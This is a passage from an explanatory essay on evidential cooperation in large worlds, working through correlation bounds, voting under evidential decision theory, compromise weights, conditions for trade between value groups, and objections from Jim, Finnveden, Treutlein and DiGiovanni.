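If all the agents have the same base rate, the bound implies that an average agent's total influence over the others can't be lower than −1, however many there are, but can be as high as n − 1. For example, a player who knows that exactly ten of the 20 players will cooperate has a total influence of −1, because nine of the others cooperate if she does and ten cooperate if she doesn't.

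Oesterheld suggests that someone who doesn't know whether her correlations are mostly positive or mostly negative should act as though they are positive, because her choice matters much more if they are. He adds that the argument may not work, depending on how likely she thinks the various covariances are.

Agents who do the opposite can be common without violating the bound. Suppose 20 agents form two camps of ten, and each camp always does the opposite of the other. An agent has an influence of 1 over each of the nine others in her camp and −1 over each of the ten in the other camp, so her total is −1, exactly at the limit. If she considered only her own camp, her total would be 9. Including the other camp removes her reason to cooperate, so the case for cooperating with a wide class depends on like-minded agents outnumbering their opposites.

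Wilkinson thinks we should expect more agents to be positively correlated with us than negatively. We know many people whose preferences and reasoning resemble ours, and it would be surprising if we were so unusual that most agents elsewhere did the opposite of what we do. Even if 40% of Oesterheld's billion agents were negatively correlated with us, as strongly as the rest were positively correlated, we could still expect 2 million more cooperators.

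Oesterheld doubts that evolution would produce many agents who reason as we do and then reverse the conclusion. If an agent's choices have no correlation with those of others, she doesn't need to turn herself into such an agent to defect while they cooperate, because she can defect without changing. If the correlation is positive, changing herself is evidence that the others do the same, so she should expect more defection than if she had cooperated. An agent built to do the opposite of everyone else would also have to cooperate whenever they defected.

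### Voting in large elections

Decision theorists often use national elections as a realistic example of weak influence over many people. Ahmed argues briefly that EDT can justify voting in one, and *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) develops the case at length. Its example is a voter in New Jersey who prefers Daisy to Donald but would miss a couple of hours of work by voting. Polls put Daisy's share of the state's vote between 56% and 64% and give her well over a 99% chance of winning there. Under CDT, the voter should not vote, because one more vote will almost certainly change nothing.

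Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan estimate that even a voter in a closely contested state has only about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the whole election. They still argue that voting is rational for a typical person who cares how the result affects others.

Under EDT, a New Jersey resident's decision to vote is also evidence that similar people will vote, including those in closely contested states. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites studies showing that members of the same demographic group tend to vote alike. It also cites psychological research in which people estimated how common a response was more accurately if they had first said how they would respond, which suggests that one's own choice is evidence about how others will choose.

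According to the paper, this information can still be useful when there are polls, because the result in contested states remains uncertain and polls can also reveal how similar voters are. We can add that a tiny average influence may still produce a large total. Suppose the voter starts with a uniform prior about the share of 10 million like-minded people in contested states who will vote, and then sees a perfectly reliable poll of 5,000 of them. In the Beta model, c falls from 1/3 to about 0.0002, but the total influence is about 2,000 votes. If a single vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, 2,000 votes have a chance of roughly 1 in 5,000.

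These votes help Daisy only if they aren't matched by extra votes for Donald. The tax plan that brings her supporters to the polls may also bring out her opponents. According to *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, but even partial cancellation could weaken the case considerably. If the voter's decision is also evidence of 1,900 extra votes for Donald, the net gain is only 100 votes. The paper also notes that turnout on both sides may become more closely linked as people increasingly live and associate with their own side, and it leaves the overall effect open.

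Under EDT, a person who finds that she always votes for the loser might have reason to vote for the worse candidate. The paper accepts this odd result but points out that it can't apply to most people. If one member of a group of ten always does the opposite of the other nine, each of the nine agrees with the other eight and disagrees only with the tenth.

Much of the evidence about similar voters concerns shared demographics. Under FDT, shared demographics give no more reason to act than the shared nationality in MacAskill's example, so only voters who share the relevant reasoning would count. *'Rationality' of voting in elections* applies logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes FDT, and concludes that voting can plausibly be rational for large numbers of people, though not for everyone in every election. For example, too little may depend on the result if the candidates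 are very similar.

### Smaller groups

Most groups in which people cooperate are much smaller than an electorate. In a group of 100, an influence of 0.01 over each of the others amounts to about one extra cooperator, which isn't enough in the donation game. With so few agents, the effects a person causes are likely to matter more than what her choice indicates about the others' choices, which is one reason Oesterheld gives for thinking that superrationality seldom matters on Earth.

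He also points out that people usually meet more than once. They can cooperate using strategies such as tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Such strategies work under CDT and don't require the players to think alike.

Oesterheld's remaining reasons come from evolution. Relatives resemble one another, and our ancestors often faced situations like the prisoner's dilemma, so natural selection could have favoured people who cooperated because they reasoned alike. Yet most people don't seem to reason this way, perhaps because an instinct to help very similar people is a simpler solution. This means that someone who cooperates on superrational grounds has little influence over most people, though it doesn't show that most people would be wrong to reason superrationally.

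### Infinite populations

In an infinite universe, the player may have an influence of 0.01, or of one in a billion, over each of infinitely many agents. Her total influence is infinite in both cases. She then can't use ordinary arithmetic to decide whether to cooperate, because the total value in the universe may be infinite whatever she does.

Wilkinson uses a principle called Expansionism to compare such outcomes. We choose a starting point, add up the value within a certain distance of it, and then let that distance grow. One outcome is better than another if, for every starting point, there is a distance beyond which its total is always higher. With an influence of 0.01, a region containing a million correlated agents has about 10,000 more cooperators if the player cooperates. A region with two million has about 20,000 more, so the difference grows with the region.

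In an infinite population, a claim such as "99.99% of agents don't correlate with us" can only mean that the share of uncorrelated agents approaches 99.99% as we count over larger regions. Oesterheld is unsure whether infinite influence makes the problem of comparing infinite values harder or helps to solve it, but he expects a solution to preserve most of the conclusions that hold for finite populations.

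## How much weight do agents with other values get when correlation is uneven?

If an agent's choices are evidence about the choices of enough distant agents, she may have reason to take part in ECL, but she still has to decide how much weight to give their values. She could count their values equally with her own, or help those agents only when she would give up almost nothing by doing so. Oesterheld argues that all cooperators should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions, so her own values would get no special treatment.

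He assumes that if every cooperator likes one prospect at least as much as another, their compromise should rank it at least as high. A version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the compromise must be a weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so an agent could satisfy the assumption by giving all the weight to her own values.

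Oesterheld thinks that biased weights waste opportunities. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions must each choose between producing 10 units of what they value themselves and 12 units of what the other values. If each gives the other's values half the weight of her own, both choose the 10. With equal weights, both would choose the 12, and each would receive 12 units of what she values instead of 10. A smaller bias would still rule out some exchanges that benefit both, and an agent who biases her weights has evidence that the others are biasing theirs. Oesterheld is moderately confident that all biased compromises waste opportunities, but says he has no formal proof.

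Treutlein later proved a related result, assuming that each agent's total utility is the sum of what the individual agents contribute to it and that agents can shift their efforts smoothly from one set of values to another. Under these assumptions, two agents who maximise different weighted sums of utilities could both do better. Suppose Alice gives up one unit of what she values only if Bob gains at least two, and Bob has the same rule. When they stop helping each other, each could still give the other almost two units and lose only one. If both gave a little more, both would gain. They can keep gaining this way until they trade at the same rate, which means that they use the same weights.

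Even if everyone uses the same weights, those weights need not count each agent's values equally. If everyone counted Alice's values three times, nobody could gain without someone else losing, but few would agree to that. Oesterheld therefore wants everyone to expect the same gain from the compromise. He suggests that scaling utility functions to have equal variance may be a promising way to set the weights, but Treutlein shows that this can leave a participant worse off than no compromise at all. In his example, one player can give up 1 unit to provide the other with 3, while the second player cannot help in return. The two utility functions have the same variance, so they get equal weight and the first player has to make the sacrifice. Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would have had without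 a compromise.

Oesterheld acknowledges that many of his arguments assume perfect correlation. If an agent has more influence over those who share her values than over those who don't, her decision to be impartial is evidence that her own side will sacrifice more than the other side.

### A condition for a deal

A paperclip maximiser who is considering making staples needs to know which choice by a staple maximiser corresponds to her own. Finnveden suggests that both could decide whether to follow the same general procedure. Anyone following it looks for a joint policy that is fair, that others could easily arrive at, and under which every participant expects to do better than by simply pursuing her own values. Because the procedure doesn't refer to anyone's particular circumstances, one agent's decision to follow it might be strong evidence about another's, even if the policy requires them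 to do very different things. Cooperators could use simpler rules, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* warns that one such rule is very vague and would produce far less than the greatest possible gains.

Suppose the policy asks A to give up lA of what A values, which provides B with a gain of gB. It asks B to give up lB, which provides A with gA. Let cAB be A's influence over B, and cBA be B's influence over A. Each expects to benefit from following the policy if

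cAB × gA > lA, and cBA × gB > lB.

If B can do more or less than this, we can multiply both B's loss and A's gain by a factor k. A then needs k to be greater than lA/(cAB × gA), while B needs it to be less than (cBA × gB)/lB. There is a k that suits both only if

(cAB × cBA × gA × gB) / (lA × lB) > 1.

For example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can send Alice any sum he likes, and each has an influence of 0.5 over the other. The left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25, so a deal is possible. Alice gains if Bob sends more than $2, and Bob gains if he sends less than $2.50. At $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents.

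Finnveden then considers two agents in different parts of the universe. Alice values only paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob values only staples and can make either for $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up. If each has an influence of 0.1 over the other, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, so there is no deal.

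The result changes if there are huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob. Suppose each agent has an influence of 0.1 over each member of the other group and 0.2 over each member of her own. When Alice follows the policy, the main cost to her values is no longer the paperclips she fails to make herself, but those that other paperclip maximisers fail to make because they are following it too. With nA agents in her group and nB in Bob's, the policy is worthwhile for her if

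nB × cAB × gA > nA × cAA × lA,

where cAA is her influence over each other member of her own group. Bob's condition is the same with A and B swapped. If either side can adjust how much it gives, a deal is possible when

(cAB × cBA × gA × gB) / (cAA × cBB × lA × lB) > 1.

In the example, this is (0.1 × 0.1 × 6) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5, so the two groups can trade even though two isolated agents couldn't.

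If the groups are the same size, each staple maximiser has to make between two and three paperclips for every paperclip that a paperclip maximiser gives up. Suppose there are a million agents in each group and the policy sets this number at 2.5. If Alice follows it, she can expect 100,000 more staple maximisers to follow it and make 250,000 paperclips, and 200,000 more paperclip maximisers to follow it and give up 200,000. If Bob follows it, he can expect a net gain of 100,000 staples.

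### Why the group sizes cancel

The numbers nA and nB don't appear in the final condition because the terms of the deal can compensate for them. If there were ten times as many staple maximisers, there would still be a range of workable terms, but each staple maximiser would have to make between 0.2 and 0.3 paperclips instead of between two and three.

The deal requires both sides to agree about the relative sizes of the two groups. Finnveden points out that agents might reasonably disagree, because each may take its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common. Suppose each group thinks it is twice as large as the other. The paperclip maximisers would then want more than four paperclips from each staple maximiser, who would offer fewer than 1.5. The left-hand side falls from 1.5 to 0.375, so the deal fails.

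Weakening every influence by the same factor doesn't affect the condition either, as long as the groups are large enough for an agent's own sacrifice to be negligible. If all four influences were a thousand times smaller, Alice would expect a thousand times less help from the other group, but also a thousand times less sacrifice from her own. Finnveden notes that the formula also works for small groups if we include an agent's influence over herself, which is 1, in her average influence over her group. A deal then requires at least 18 agents on each side with the original influences, and about 22,000 with influences a thousand times weaker.

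What matters is how an agent's influence over the other group compares with her influence over her own. Call this ratio r and suppose it is the same for both sides. Let the combined leverage be (gA × gB) / (lA × lB), which is 6 in the example. The condition is then

r² × combined leverage > 1.

With a leverage of 6, r must exceed about 0.41, and in the example it is 0.5. If r were 0.1, the leverage would have to exceed 100, so each side would typically need to be able to give the other more than ten times what it gave up. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) finds it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values, which would make r small.

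In the symmetrical case, r is also the weight an agent should give to the other group's values relative to her own, so she should help when the benefit to them, multiplied by r, is greater than her own loss. In the earlier choice between 10 units for oneself and 12 for the other, an agent with r at 0.5 should keep the 10. With a million agents on each side, a decision to be impartial would bring her values 100,000 × 12 = 1.2 million units from the other group, but her own group would give up 200,000 × 10 = 2 million. She would be better off if everyone became impartial, but her impartiality isn't strong enough evidence that the other group will be impartial too. Oesterheld's argument against biased weights therefore applies only where correlation across values is about as strong as correlation within them.

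Finnveden expects the ratio to be below 1 for most agents, because an agent should have more influence over agents that are more similar to it. An exception could be a person who follows EDT and thinks that few people alive today do so but many future AI systems will. That person might have more influence over an average AI system than over an average person. But those AI systems would then have little influence over people, so the person's ratio would be high and the AI systems' ratio low. Finnveden is fairly convinced that the product of the two ratios is below 1 in all reasonable situations, but hasn't worked out what conditions would guarantee it.

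We can show that the product can't exceed 1 when the groups are large and both sides use the same probabilities. An agent's influence over another equals the covariance between their choices, divided by the variance of her own choice. When we multiply the two ratios, the variances cancel and leave

(covariance between groups)² / (covariance within A × covariance within B).

In a large group, individual quirks average out, so the covariance between two members is about the same as the variance of the share of members who cooperate. The product is therefore the square of the correlation between the two groups' shares, so it can't exceed 1. In the paperclip example, the product is 0.25, so this correlation is 0.5. Two individuals may be almost uncorrelated because each is so unpredictable, even though the shares of cooperators in their groups rise and fall together.

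### Beliefs about who else exists

In Treutlein's model, an agent's type includes her values and her opportunities to promote her own and other values. An agent of type t assigns probability p(t'|t) to any other agent being of type t'. If there are many agents, she gains from a compromise when what she expects from other types, weighted by these probabilities, exceeds what her own type gives up, weighted by p(t|t). An agent who is certain that everyone shares her type has nobody to trade with. Treutlein's probabilities therefore play the same role as the influences and group sizes in Finnveden's condition.

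These probabilities can also reflect doubt about whether other agents reason as she does. Treutlein splits each type into cooperators, who use the same decision procedure or an equivalent one, and everyone else, whose choices he treats as independent of the cooperators' choices. Only cooperators affect the comparison between acts, so an agent multiplies p(t'|t) by the probability that someone of type t' is a cooperator.

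Suppose half of all other agents share her values. She thinks that 40% of these agents reason as she does, but that only 10% of the agents with different values do. The cooperators who share her values then make up 20% of all agents, and those who don't make up 5%. She should make the same decision as if everyone reasoned as she does but 80% of agents shared her values. Her decision would be the same if the figures were 4% and 1%, because the ratio would still be four to one.

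Treutlein admits that the split is too simple. A cooperator might regard her cooperation as evidence that some agents outside her procedure will defect, whereas Treutlein assumes that it gives her no evidence about them. Treutlein also assumes that all agents start with the same prior over types and know that they do, and isn't sure how much of the analysis holds without this assumption.

### How fast the gains shrink

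Treutlein uses the model to calculate how much two types with equal resources can gain by cooperating. Each type can divide its resources between its own values and the other's. If the benefit grows with the square root of the resources spent on a goal, the second unit adds less than the first, so both types gain when each funds both goals. The table shows the gain over no cooperation under the Nash bargaining solution. For logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gain also depends on how many units of resources each type has.

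| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gain falls roughly with the square of the probability when that probability is small. Stuart Armstrong found this effect in earlier work on trade between agents that never interact, and called it a "double decrease". An agent who thinks the other type is less common expects fewer of its members to help her. Each of them also spends less on her values, because they think her type is less common too. At a probability of 25%, each type devotes only 10% of its resources to the other's values.

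Under logarithmic returns, that share is 25%, the same as the probability. A small investment in a neglected goal is so valuable that each type keeps making it even when it doubts that the other is common. With a billion units, the gain falls almost in proportion to the probability. Treutlein connects this with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where resources are so plentiful that reaching any agreement matters far more than getting a larger share.

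Treutlein's result about shared weights still applies to these agreements, even though they look biased because each type spends more on its own values. The result concerns expected utilities, and each type thinks its own members are more common. At a probability of 25%, an agent of either type counts a unit produced for the other type as a third of a unit produced for her own. If both types started counting the units equally, each would expect to do worse than under the agreement, because each expects three times as many of its own members as of the other type's to make the change.

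### Influence over those one cares about

We can reach a similar condition without dividing agents into groups, by considering how much an agent cares about each of the others and how much she influences each one. Suppose two strangers must each decide whether to accept a 1% risk of death to spare the other a 2% risk. Let K be the value one player puts on the other's survival compared with her own, and c her influence over his choice. In a single game, the effects of kindness and correlation roughly add, so she should cooperate if K + c is more than about 0.5.

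Now suppose pairs of strangers play this game throughout a very large universe. If she cooperates, she should expect a higher proportion of players everywhere to cooperate. The benefits go to their partners, whom she cares about to an average degree, but the costs fall on the cooperators themselves. She should therefore cooperate if

2 × (average c) × (average K) > average of (c × K).

The right-hand side is large if she has most influence over the people she cares about most. If she cares only about players who share her values, she should cooperate if her average influence over them is less than twice her average influence over everyone. Suppose they make up 10% of players, and her influence is 0.2 over each of them and 0.1 over each of the rest. Her average influence over everyone is then 0.11. Twice that is 0.22, slightly more than 0.2, so she should cooperate. As her values become rarer,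 the condition approaches r > 1/2. Finnveden's formula gives the same threshold when each side can provide two units for every one it gives up.

An impartial player, who values everyone's survival equally, always satisfies the condition. A selfish player may care only about beings very similar to her, and these are the players she influences most. She therefore has much less reason to cooperate, even if her average influence is the same.

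The player's decision can also be linked to her partner's if he tries to predict her and cooperates only if he expects her to. He may know her only as a member of some class, such as people who overthink. Suppose the class has 1,000 members, each facing a partner like this, and the partners' beliefs about how often members cooperate are accurate. One more cooperator then raises the probability that each partner assigns to a member cooperating by only 0.1 percentage points. This does almost nothing for the player herself, but the other 999 members benefit as much as she does. If she cares about each of them as much as herself, she has about as much reason to cooperate as if her partner could predict her individually. This argument assumes that the partners' beliefs track the class's real behaviour, which seems a demanding assumption if they have never met a member.

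### Beliefs that support cooperation

Treutlein assumes, in working out the gains from compromise, that the other agents will carry out their part. To check whether doing so could be rational for all of them, he uses Spohn's dependency equilibria, in which each agent's act is the best one given what it indicates about the others' acts.

In one of his examples, an agent can produce either 3 units for her own type and none for the other, or 2 units for each. Agents of the same type always act alike, and any other agent is equally likely to be of either type. Suppose there is only one other agent, and the two types are also certain to act alike. If she cooperates, she expects 2 units from herself and 2 from the other agent, for a total of 4. If she defects, she expects 3 from herself and an average of 1.5 from the other, for a total of 4.5, so cooperation isn't rational even with perfect correlation.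 With ten other agents, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18, so universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

Correlation between the types can also be weaker than this. With ten others, an agent's influence over each member of the other type has to exceed 0.6. This threshold falls towards 0.5 as the number of agents grows, which is the limit Finnveden's condition implies when influence within each type is 1 and the combined leverage is 4.

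The proof of Treutlein's theorem about improvements on an ordinary equilibrium shows the theorem's limits. Suppose the agents are almost certain that everyone will carry out the compromise, but assign a tiny probability to everyone acting as in the ordinary equilibrium. If an agent carries out her part, she can be almost certain that the others do too. If she doesn't, she must be in the unlikely case where nobody does. Carrying out her part therefore looks at least as good to her as not doing so, however small the probability of that case.

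The proof assumes the strongest possible correlation between cooperators, so it doesn't establish whether an agent has that much influence. It also supports many incompatible deals. With perfect correlation and groups of equal size, the paperclip and staple maximisers could settle on any rate between one and six paperclips for each paperclip given up. Each of these deals is a dependency equilibrium, as is the outcome where nobody cooperates. Treutlein also proves that if the agents' choices are independent, only ordinary equilibria remain. He suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution because it follows from plausible axioms, but leaves open whether an agent can rigorously justify inferring that others will choose it if she does.

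### When two agents exclude a third

Finnveden lists several problems with his procedure. It is easiest to defend if all the agents know one another's beliefs, but in practice they would have to guess those beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs. It is also unclear whether a rough attempt to follow the procedure is evidence that more sophisticated agents follow a much better version, especially if they would revise it after further thought. The procedure also has agents compare following it only with ignoring everyone else's values, though they might do even better under some other scheme of cooperation.

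He illustrates this last problem with three players, i, j and k. Each has a button:

- i's button takes $1 from i and $1 from k, and gives $3 to j.
- j's button takes $1 from j and $1 from k, and gives $3 to i.
- k's button takes $1 from k, and gives $1 each to i and j.

The players can also transfer money to one another. If i and j press their buttons and k doesn't, i and j each gain $2 and k loses $2. If all three press, i and j each gain $3 and k loses $3, for a total gain of $3. Including k would benefit i and j only if they got more than $4 between them, which would leave k with a loss. Under Finnveden's procedure, all three should gain something, perhaps $1 each. But i and j both do better by cooperating with each other and ignoring k, and each can expect the other to reason the same way. Finnveden thinks this outcome is more likely, unless i and j have some wider reason to treat people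 fairly.

Treutlein finds the same difficulty in a game where three players receive 5, 5 and 15 units if they all pursue their own values. If the first two cooperate, they receive 8 each, but the third gets only 5. No outcome gives the third player at least 15 and the others at least 8. Treutlein proves that games like this, where each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions, always have a compromise that no group would gain by abandoning. The proof assumes that those who leave expect the remaining players to form whichever efficient compromise is worst for those who left. Such a compromise can leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. An agent with unpopular values may therefore get little weight even from agents whose choices are closely correlated with hers.

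Player k may still have a reason to help. If i and j are going to cooperate anyway, k loses $2 by doing nothing. Pressing the button costs another $1 but might be evidence that i and j will share some of their gains. If they sent k $1.50 between them, k would lose only $1.50 overall, while i and j would each end up with $2.25. Finnveden doesn't know whether k could reasonably believe this, or how to build it into a general procedure. The procedure would have to assume that i and j cooperate whatever k does, while k would prefer that nobody cooperated.

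## Do agents with different values correlate with me at all?

If an agent's choices are evidence only about agents who share her values, she has nobody to trade with under ECL. Her influence over another group divided by her influence over her own, the ratio r, would be zero, and no amount of leverage could make a deal possible.

Oesterheld expects correlation to reach further than this, because a decision theory covers how an agent should pursue its aims but not what those aims should be. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser can both follow EDT and accept the argument for ECL, since the argument doesn't depend on what either wants to make. Philosophers call this independence between an agent's values and its skill in pursuing them "orthogonality". If good reasoning instead led everyone to the same values, agents who reasoned alike would already want the same things and might have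 nothing to trade.

If an agent's values don't affect whether she accepts the argument for ECL, a difference in values should weaken the correlation no more than a difference in basketball skill does between near copies in the donation game.

That condition needs support, because two traits can be compatible without being statistically independent. A person of any height can speak Dutch, but Dutch speakers are taller than average. Likewise, agents with any values could follow EDT, but the agents whose choices correlate most closely with ours might mostly share our values.

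### What a correlation requires

Jim's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that sharing a decision theory is far from enough for agents to correlate. He wrote the post in June 2023 and published it later with light edits. He warns that it states his views more strongly than he held them and may not reflect his current views, and he thinks DiGiovanni has since made the same case better.

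On his account, two agents' choices are linked only if the agents meet three conditions, which he set out in 2022. Their decision theories must be compatible. They must form beliefs in similar enough ways that the same information would lead them to the same view about whether they are linked. They must also have seen compatible evidence. If Alice and a counterpart both follow EDT but only Alice believes that they are linked, she cooperates and he defects.

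Jim thinks people underestimate how rarely two agents meet all three conditions. Alice might react to the same fact differently depending on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person who tells her. Jim says that on an ambitious day he would start by assuming that he and his counterpart were not linked, look for reasons to think otherwise, estimate the probability of a link and calculate whether to cooperate. On another day, he would decide that the search wasn't worth his time and defect. So even two slightly different versions of Jim might not be linked.

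One objection to these conditions is that decision theory normally starts from the beliefs agents hold, however they came to hold them. Suppose Alice and Bob form their beliefs by different methods and from different evidence but happen to end up with the same ones, including the belief that they share all their beliefs and use the same decision procedure. It seems that they should cooperate and that their histories are irrelevant.

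A defender of the conditions can reply that believing in a link doesn't create one. If Bob is a simple program that always cooperates, Alice may cooperate because she believes they are linked. Their choices then match, but Bob would have cooperated even if she had defected. The example shows that matching choices needn't be correlated, but it doesn't answer the objection, because such a program doesn't share Alice's decision procedure. If Bob instead has the same beliefs and procedure as Alice, her influence over him is strong whatever his history. The objector also grants that, in practice, agents seldom reach the same beliefs without similar methods and evidence. So the two sides could agree about how rare such links are while disagreeing about why.

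Even if links are as fragile as Jim says, that alone doesn't favour agents who share one's values. Moods and voices would also break Alice's links with people who want exactly what she wants. In a large universe, weakening all her influences by the same factor doesn't change which deals are possible. To show that r is small, Jim needs a reason why links between agents with different values are especially rare.

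### Shared origins

He offers one with two premises. The first is that linked agents are much more likely to have a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or mental architecture, than to have developed the same way of thinking independently. Jim compares this with biology, where animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, and convergent evolution is rarer. The second premise is that an origin that links two agents' choices has probably also shaped what they value. So an agent linked to Alice probably has values closer to hers than a typical superrational agent does. Jim notes that Tobias Baumann has made a similar argument.

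He challenges the assumption, which he finds implicit in Oesterheld's paper, that the agents we correlate with have values roughly representative of those of superrational agents in general. If this is true, we could study what such agents tend to value, for example by asking what values evolution tends to produce, and promote those values.

An example with invented numbers shows why shared origins would undermine this plan. Suppose there are a million superrational agents, and 10,000 of them share an origin with Alice. Among those 10,000, 60% have her values, and 20% of those with her values and 20% of those without them are linked to her. Among the other 990,000, 10% have her values and one in 1,000 is linked to her.

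| | All agents | Linked to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Shared origin, her values | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Shared origin, other values | 4,000 | 800 |
| Separate origin, her values | 99,000 | 99 |
| Separate origin, other values | 891,000 | 891 |

Only about 10% of all these agents have Alice's values, but 43% of those linked to her do. Even if she sets aside everyone who shares her values, the remaining linked agents are not typical of the rest. Fewer than one in 200 agents with other values share her origin, but nearly half of the linked ones do. Jim makes the same point without numbers, arguing that an agent with other values must have become linked to Alice in one of a few specific ways, and that it would be surprising if agents of every kind were equally likely to do so.

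The example assumes that the first premise is true, since two thirds of the linked agents share Alice's origin. Jim defends this premise by imagining that Alice, after lunch, plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against two opponents. One is Alice before lunch, and the other is a superrational agent picked at random from the universe who does not share her origin. He expects readers to bet confidently that she is linked to her earlier self.

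They should, but the bet concerns only how likely each opponent is to be linked to her. Whether most linked agents share her origin also depends on how many agents of each sort there are. If only 100 of the million shared her origin, 20 of them would be linked to her, compared with about 1,000 of the others, so nearly all her links would be with agents who came to think like her independently. Jim would probably answer that one in 1,000 is far too high for agents with separate origins, because he thinks they are less likely to meet all his conditions than two species are to evolve the same appearance. He doesn't estimate either number, and in a very large universe both could be tiny.

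The second premise fits some human disagreements badly. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* discusses two groups of longtermists, people who give great weight to how the far future goes. Upside-focused longtermists mainly want to bring about a very good future, while downside-focused ones mainly want to prevent very bad outcomes, especially suffering. Despite this difference, members of the two groups share a species and often a good deal of reading, and some people on each side have thought about ECL in similar ways. Finnveden thinks these real examples make the case for cooperation between the groups more robust. Each group also knows what the other wants, rather than having to guess.

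Jim claims only that origins have a large influence on values, so this doesn't refute him. But it suggests that a cooperator could start with the value systems whose supporters she has seen reason as she does. According to Finnveden, upside- and downside-focused people should take good opportunities to help each other, choose their work partly by what each side does best, and avoid helping their own cause when that would do considerable harm to the other.

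### Values one can't predict

Jim also concludes that linked agents either roughly share one's values or have values that one can hardly predict, which makes it hard to cooperate beyond such familiar groups. Alice could try to trace every path by which an agent might become linked to her and work out what agents on each path would value. Jim thinks this would take simulations accurate enough to follow tiny causes to their large effects, and that the resources would be better used for her original aims. He thinks rougher guesses don't help either, because a wrong guess makes her a "sucker" who gives something up and receives nothing. He would therefore have her assume that ECL changes nothing in practice unless she has strong evidence that it does.

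Oesterheld had already raised a version of this worry. He admits that we can't currently use ECL to decide whether to lobby for or against mass surveillance or the death penalty, but he thinks we have some weak evidence about what other cooperators want. Jim accepts that we have such evidence about superrational agents in general, but denies that it applies to those whose decisions correlate with ours.

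How much this matters depends on whether a cooperator needs to know another agent's values in detail. Finnveden considers people whose idea of a good future depends on many peculiarly human things, but who object to suffering wherever it occurs. Far more agents may share their concern about suffering than share their vision of a good future. If ten times as many do, but are less similar to these people and correlate with them half as strongly on average, reducing suffering becomes five times as valuable. This calculation doesn't require a list of everyone's values, but it does require an estimate of how fast correlation falls as agents become less similar. If Jim is right, halving is much too optimistic. If the correlation fell to a twentieth, having ten times as many agents would not make up for it.

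Finnveden expects future actors to be in a better position than we are to act on ECL, partly because they will know much more about which value systems exist. That knowledge might eventually solve the problem of prediction and so help with Jim's objection, but it wouldn't be enough if DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. In that case, an agent who knew exactly what distant strangers wanted would still gain little by providing it, because her doing so would be hardly any evidence that they would reciprocate. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making that makes this difference in correlation plausible, and presents a reason to doubt that ECL can guide humans or early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too.

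### Committing to help in general

Whether values affect a correlation may depend on which decision we consider. A paperclip maximiser might make a staple, which few other agents have any occasion to do, but agents of every kind could decide to follow Finnveden's general procedure for finding a fair deal. A resolution to avoid seriously harming other cooperators' values, for example, falls between these extremes. The more general the resolution, the easier it is to say what another agent would do if it made the same one.

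Some supporters of ECL rest their case on the most general resolution of this kind, in which an agent commits herself to doing her best, from now on, for the combined values of all the agents with whom she cooperates. They assume that this commitment is natural enough to occur to many different agents, that it is possible to make, and that agents are in fairly similar positions when they consider making it. Under these assumptions, each agent who commits herself gives evidence that the others do too, even if one will go on to make staples and another to fund hospitals. The commitment also has to be sincere, because a half-hearted attempt would be evidence that others' attempts are half-hearted.

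The proposal avoids the problem of deciding what counts as cooperating. Suppose you can transfer any sum to a stranger, who has three options. He can keep $1 for himself, keep it and also give you $1 at no cost to himself, or give up his $1 so that you receive $10. You might think he would give you the free $1 anyway, while he considers it a favour. If you then try to match his generosity, you will disagree about how generous he has been. Agents can commit to helping before they settle this question, though they still have to settle it to know how much help to give.

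Critics doubt the second and third assumptions. A person's sincere intention doesn't guarantee that she will act on it later. Suppose she commits herself and later can do something that is much better for a broad range of values than for her own. She asks whether doing it would make it true that she had really committed herself earlier, and therefore that others had too. The critics suspect it wouldn't. She already knows how she reached her earlier decision, and this knowledge screens off the correlation, much as noticing an urge does in the tickle defence. Her act is now evidence only of what agents who decide as she does would do in this concrete situation, and most of those agents may share her values.

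### One example under two descriptions

Suppose Ruth wants only to reduce suffering, and that other parts of the universe contain a million agents like her and a million art lovers. An agent of either kind can give up 1 unit of what she values to provide the other group with 3 units of what it values. Helping is worthwhile if r is above one third. The influences below are invented. The first row reflects what supporters of the general commitment expect, and the second reflects what critics expect. The gain in the first row assumes that everyone who makes the commitment keeps it.

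| Ruth's choice | Influence over each agent like her | Influence over each art lover | r | Net gain for her values if she helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to make the commitment | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 450,000 |
| Whether to fund an art archive | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17 | −150,000 |

Ruth should make the commitment if she expects people to keep it. If she makes it, that is evidence that 250,000 more art lovers will provide 3 units each, while 300,000 more agents like her will give up 1 unit each. A year later, she can fund an archive. She already knows that she made the commitment, so funding the archive gives her no further evidence about who else made it. If the second row describes her influence at this point, she does better to keep her unit. The art lovers are in the same position with their hospitals. If Ruth can foresee all this, she should expect nobody to keep the commitment, so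 she has no reason to make it.

A supporter can answer that Ruth's later choice can also be described in general terms. She is deciding whether to keep a commitment that has become costly, and every art lover who made the commitment will face that decision too. The first row would then apply again. A critic can insist that she is deciding whether to fund this archive, with these costs, while she can see suffering that the money would relieve.

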